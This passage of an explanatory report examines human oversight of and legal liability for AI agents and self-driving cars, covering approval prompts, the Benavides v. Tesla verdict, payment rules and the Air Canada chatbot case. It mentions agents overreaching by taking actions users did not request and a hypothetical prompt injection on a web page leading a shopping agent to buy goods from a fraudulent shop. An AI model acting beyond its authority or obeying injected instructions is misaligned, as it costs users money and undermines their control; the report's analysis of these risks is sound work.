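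The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because overreach isn't always a mistake. A traveller may welcome the offer of a $25 lounge pass, for example. No real money or private data was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, so the study can't show how people would behave after six months of such requests.

### Which kinds of human control does the evidence favour?

Unlike approval and supervision, limits set in advance still work when nobody is paying attention. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered. But people chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, perhaps because a complete ban on spending or sending would also block things they wanted. Narrower rules might be more popular, such as one that lets the system message people the user has already written to but requires it to ask before messaging anyone else.

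For the actions that remain, the evidence favours asking users less often and giving them more information each time. No experiment described here proves that people catch more dangerous actions when they see fewer prompts, but the decline from 17% to 5% makes it likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a prompt that shows the combined effect of the current step and the earlier ones it builds on. That could help in a case like the Toronto keyboard sale, where each message looked routine but together they sent a stranger to the seller's home.

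Supervision makes sense for short tasks and for failures slow enough for a person to understand the problem in time. It shouldn't be the only protection against a rare failure that happens in seconds. Even Anthropic, which argues that its check outperforms the average reviewer, advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The general lesson about habit probably applies to consumers as well as programmers, since drivers who learn to nudge the wheel behave in much the same way. The percentages don't carry over, because programmers face far more prompts than someone booking a trip, and the prompts are harder to read. The mistakes also differ. An automatic check can be trained to recognise a command that would wipe a database, but a $25 lounge pass is a mistake only if the traveller doesn't want it. A consumer agent may therefore need to ask about purchases that no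 safety check would flag.

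## Who answers for an action that no person approved?

Software can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a court or regulator has to find a person or company to answer for what it did. Who that is depends mostly on whose job it was to drive, in the case of cars, and on who gave the software access to the money, in the case of shopping. It doesn't matter much in either case whether anyone approved the particular action.

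### Why does a Level 2 driver answer for the car?

The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car must watch the road and correct the system, so traffic law generally treats that person as the driver even while software steers. If the car runs a red light, the driver gets the ticket. Failing to supervise the system can also be a crime. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the employee in the driver's seat. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

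Compensation works differently, because an injured person can sue the maker as well as the driver. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. In April 2019, McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, Electrek reported. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

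Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending at its latest update in July.

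The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber and its allies, who also filed a brief supporting Tesla, also object to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry. The first argument seems weak as a general principle, since one party can be mostly to blame for a crash while another has behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. It is harder to say whether Tesla did. If the appeals court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million for a crash in which the driver wasn't looking.

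Regulators can also act against a maker without a crash if its product's name encourages people to stop watching. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding against the company and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla, which had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the DMV dropped the threat in February 2026.

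### When does responsibility move to a company?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat while an authorised system is driving. A company, usually the carmaker or software developer, must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle as its "authorised self-driving entity". The system must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human.

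If such a car jumps a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, has not committed an offence. The regulator can instead fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. It can also be a crime for the company or its managers to hide safety information or give false information. In a car with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

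The user-in-charge must still be sober enough to drive, keep the car insured and respond to any alert to take over. If they don't respond in time, they lose their immunity. This seems harsh on someone who never noticed the alert, but it gives people a strong reason to stay awake.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, people hurt by a car that was driving itself don't have to wait for these questions to be settled. The car's insurer compensates them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has been aiming to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

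American law on driverless cars varies by state. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue the company a "notice of noncompliance", which is not a fine. The company has to report the notice to the DMV, which can restrict its permit.

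UN vehicle experts agreed a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to a vote that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to present a reasoned case that its system is safe and report on how it performs after sale. The draft covers whether a car may be sold and leaves fault and compensation to national law.

### When is a card payment unauthorised?

US law protects people well against payments they didn't authorise. A debit card payment or bank transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The credit card rules are similar, except that "apparent" authority also counts, where the cardholder has made it look as if someone may use the card.

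Authority doesn't disappear when someone misuses it, which is a problem for owners of AI agents. According to the official commentary on the debit rules, a customer who gives a relative their card is liable for everything the relative buys, even beyond what they agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop. Kiplinger compares an AI agent to a person who has borrowed a card. The comparison is imperfect because the rules refer to a "person" and software isn't one, but a court could still hold the customer liable by deciding that they made the payment themselves, using the agent as a tool.

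KSL reported that banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING are urging customers to be careful about what they let shopping agents do. The banks say customers may have to pay if an agent they authorised misinterprets their instructions.

A shopper's instruction to buy a particular pair of headphones below $80 can go wrong in three ways.

| What happened | Unauthorised under US rules? | Who probably bears the loss |
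|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a similar but cheaper model for $75 | Probably not | The shopper, unless the shop takes it back |
| The agent buys the right pair for $95 | Probably not, if the shopper gave it the card | The shopper, unless the agent's provider agrees to pay |
| A thief breaks into the shopper's account and orders ten pairs | Yes | Mostly the bank or the shop |

When an AI agent buys the wrong item, the customer's options depend on who made the mistake. If the agent ordered the right product and the shop sent the wrong one, a credit card customer can dispute the charge as a billing error. If the shop sent what the agent ordered, the customer has to rely on the shop's returns policy, although shoppers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

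In the second case, the result may depend on where the shopper set the limit. If they only typed it into a chat with the agent, the bank saw an ordinary payment of $95. If the card network had issued a payment token with an $80 cap, the network should have refused the payment, and the shopper would have a much stronger complaint if it didn't. The shopper could also claim against the agent's provider, but the provider's terms may limit what it has to pay, and few people would go to court over $15.

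The third case is the clearest, because the thief had no authority. On a credit card, the shopper's liability stops at $50. On a debit card, it is also $50 if the shopper tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card or login was stolen. After that it can rise to $500, and a shopper who ignores their statements for more than 60 days can lose more.

A hijacked agent falls somewhere between the second case and the third. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page causes the agent to buy ten pairs from a fraudulent shop. Nobody stole the shopper's password, and the shopper had let the agent pay for things. But a criminal caused the purchase, and the shopper got no benefit from it. The rules long predate AI agents, and it isn't clear how a court would decide.

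### What are banks and card companies doing about it?

In October 2026, the US banks JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts and act there, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo chose to allow them at the customer's own risk, and its terms from 24 November treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 similarly treat customers who give an agent access despite the ban as having authorised whatever it does.

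These terms may have less effect than they seem to. Customers can't sign away their rights under the federal law on electronic transfers, so a bank can't turn a theft into an authorised payment by redefining "authorised". The terms probably matter most for an agent's mistakes, where customers already had little protection.

Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is limiting agents' access while it works out who would be liable, The Paypers reported in *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. The security argument is reasonable, because a bank can't easily tell an agent from a customer when both use the same password. But banks also have money at stake. Apollo's chief economist has warned that agents could move idle cash from current accounts paying about 0.1% to accounts paying 3% or more. Paying 3% on interest-free deposits would cost the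 three banks that hold the most of them $47 billion a year. There is little evidence of harm so far. Press reports in October did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers, according to the International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases. That protection could cover the first two headphone cases, where the law mostly leaves the shopper responsible. A customer would still want to check which agents qualify and whether "incorrect" includes a purchase made by following an instruction too literally. Kiplinger also relays advice to give the agent a separate account with only a small balance.

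### Can software make a contract?

An agent's purchase is usually a valid contract even if nobody looked at it. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with a company's electronic agent, as shoppers do at an online checkout.

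The drafters treated such software as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. In law, an "agent" normally means a person or company that acts for someone else, and software has no legal personality, as Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes. Nobody can therefore recover $15 from a program, whereas a human buyer who exceeds their instructions may have to compensate their employer.

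Section 10 of the same law lets people cancel some mistaken orders. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated checkout can cancel if the checkout gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they act promptly, return the goods and haven't benefited from them. But the rule covers a person's mistake in dealing with someone else's software, so a shopper whose own agent orders 100 pairs of headphones will struggle to use it.

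In a different kind of dispute, US judges have also treated an agent's user as the one who acts. In August 2026, an appeal court cancelled a temporary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under an anti-hacking law. That reasoning helps agents get into online shops, but it would count against the user if courts applied it to mistaken purchases.

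Companies have similarly had to answer for their own chatbots. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

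Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page less than another, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the answer was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

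*Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. How far that reasoning extends to personal agents is less clear. A shopper who uses one is in some ways in Air Canada's position, but has less control. An airline can test its chatbot, rewrite its instructions or replace it, while the shopper can do little more than change some settings, so there is a good case for holding the company that built the agent responsible for at least part of the loss.

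The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, contains rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. But it would leave 27 national legal systems to decide who pays when an agent misreads an instruction, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

### The British regulators' statement

Britain's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). It describes what each regulator is doing, how they will cooperate as more people use agents, and how existing law applies.

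Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes the regulators' main legal point, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators welcome personal agents but warn of fraud, misleading recommendations and unexpected sharing of personal data. They want businesses to consider how people give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

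Responsibility is clear when a shop deploys an agent to deal with its customers, but less so when a person's own agent buys the wrong headphones, because the shop, the bank and the agent's provider may each have done what they promised.

The regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November, saying they expected companies to meet the legal requirements before launching an agent. Meta launched Muse in Britain later that month. It changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator and agreed to report voluntarily to the data protection regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

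The UK financial regulator has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that a firm should be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent and what the agent is allowed to do. A bank that checks this will find it harder to argue later that it did not know the customer had set a limit.

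### What does the EU mean by human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. The maker of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
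- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

In most cases, the required human oversight is closer to supervision than to approval. A system can comply without getting approval for each action, as long as the oversight suits its risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

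Few of the products in this report are likely to qualify as high-risk. The category covers listed uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The dosing software in an insulin pump may qualify as part of a medical device. An agent that buys headphones doesn't qualify, and Article 14 doesn't apply directly to robotaxis because cars have their own approval rules.

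The requirement is due to apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

### Should the law require approval?

Under Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, people who shop through an agent would choose, when they first use it, whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. They could change this choice at any time. The rules would not cover financial services.

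The one exception would be conflicts of interest. If a seller pays the agent's provider for proposing a deal, for example, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval, whatever setting the consumer chose. William Fry points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy things without approval, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking. A shop's assistant might never be allowed to buy from its own shop without approval. That could rule out automatic purchases at a target price, which Alexa+ offers on Amazon.

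The case for compulsory approval is strongest for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Approval gives the customer a last chance to stop a mistake that the law may otherwise leave them to pay for. Consumers also seem to want it. In one survey cited by the DRCF, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Lewis Silkin reported that people who responded to the regulators also called for confirmation before purchases, spending limits and a clear off switch.

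One argument against requiring human approval for consequential actions is that lawmakers would struggle to define them. A price threshold is easy to write, but it would have missed the message that gave a stranger Matt Robb's address in Toronto. A broader rule would catch that message along with hundreds of harmless ones, and experiments on approval suggest that people would soon stop reading the requests. Waiting for approval could also cause harm if the system controls an insulin pump or an emergency brake.

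Approval can also move blame onto someone who had little real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. If a tap on "approve" always made the customer liable, companies would have good reason to ask for approval often without explaining much about what the customer was approving.

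Lawmakers could require approval without making the customer bear the whole loss. US credit card law limits a cardholder's loss from theft to $50, even if the cardholder carelessly left the card in a bar. Banks and shops bear most of the rest, which gives them a reason to invest in detecting fraud. A similar cap on customers' losses from agents' mistakes would give companies that build agents a reason to ask clear questions and to prevent errors that customers are likely to miss.
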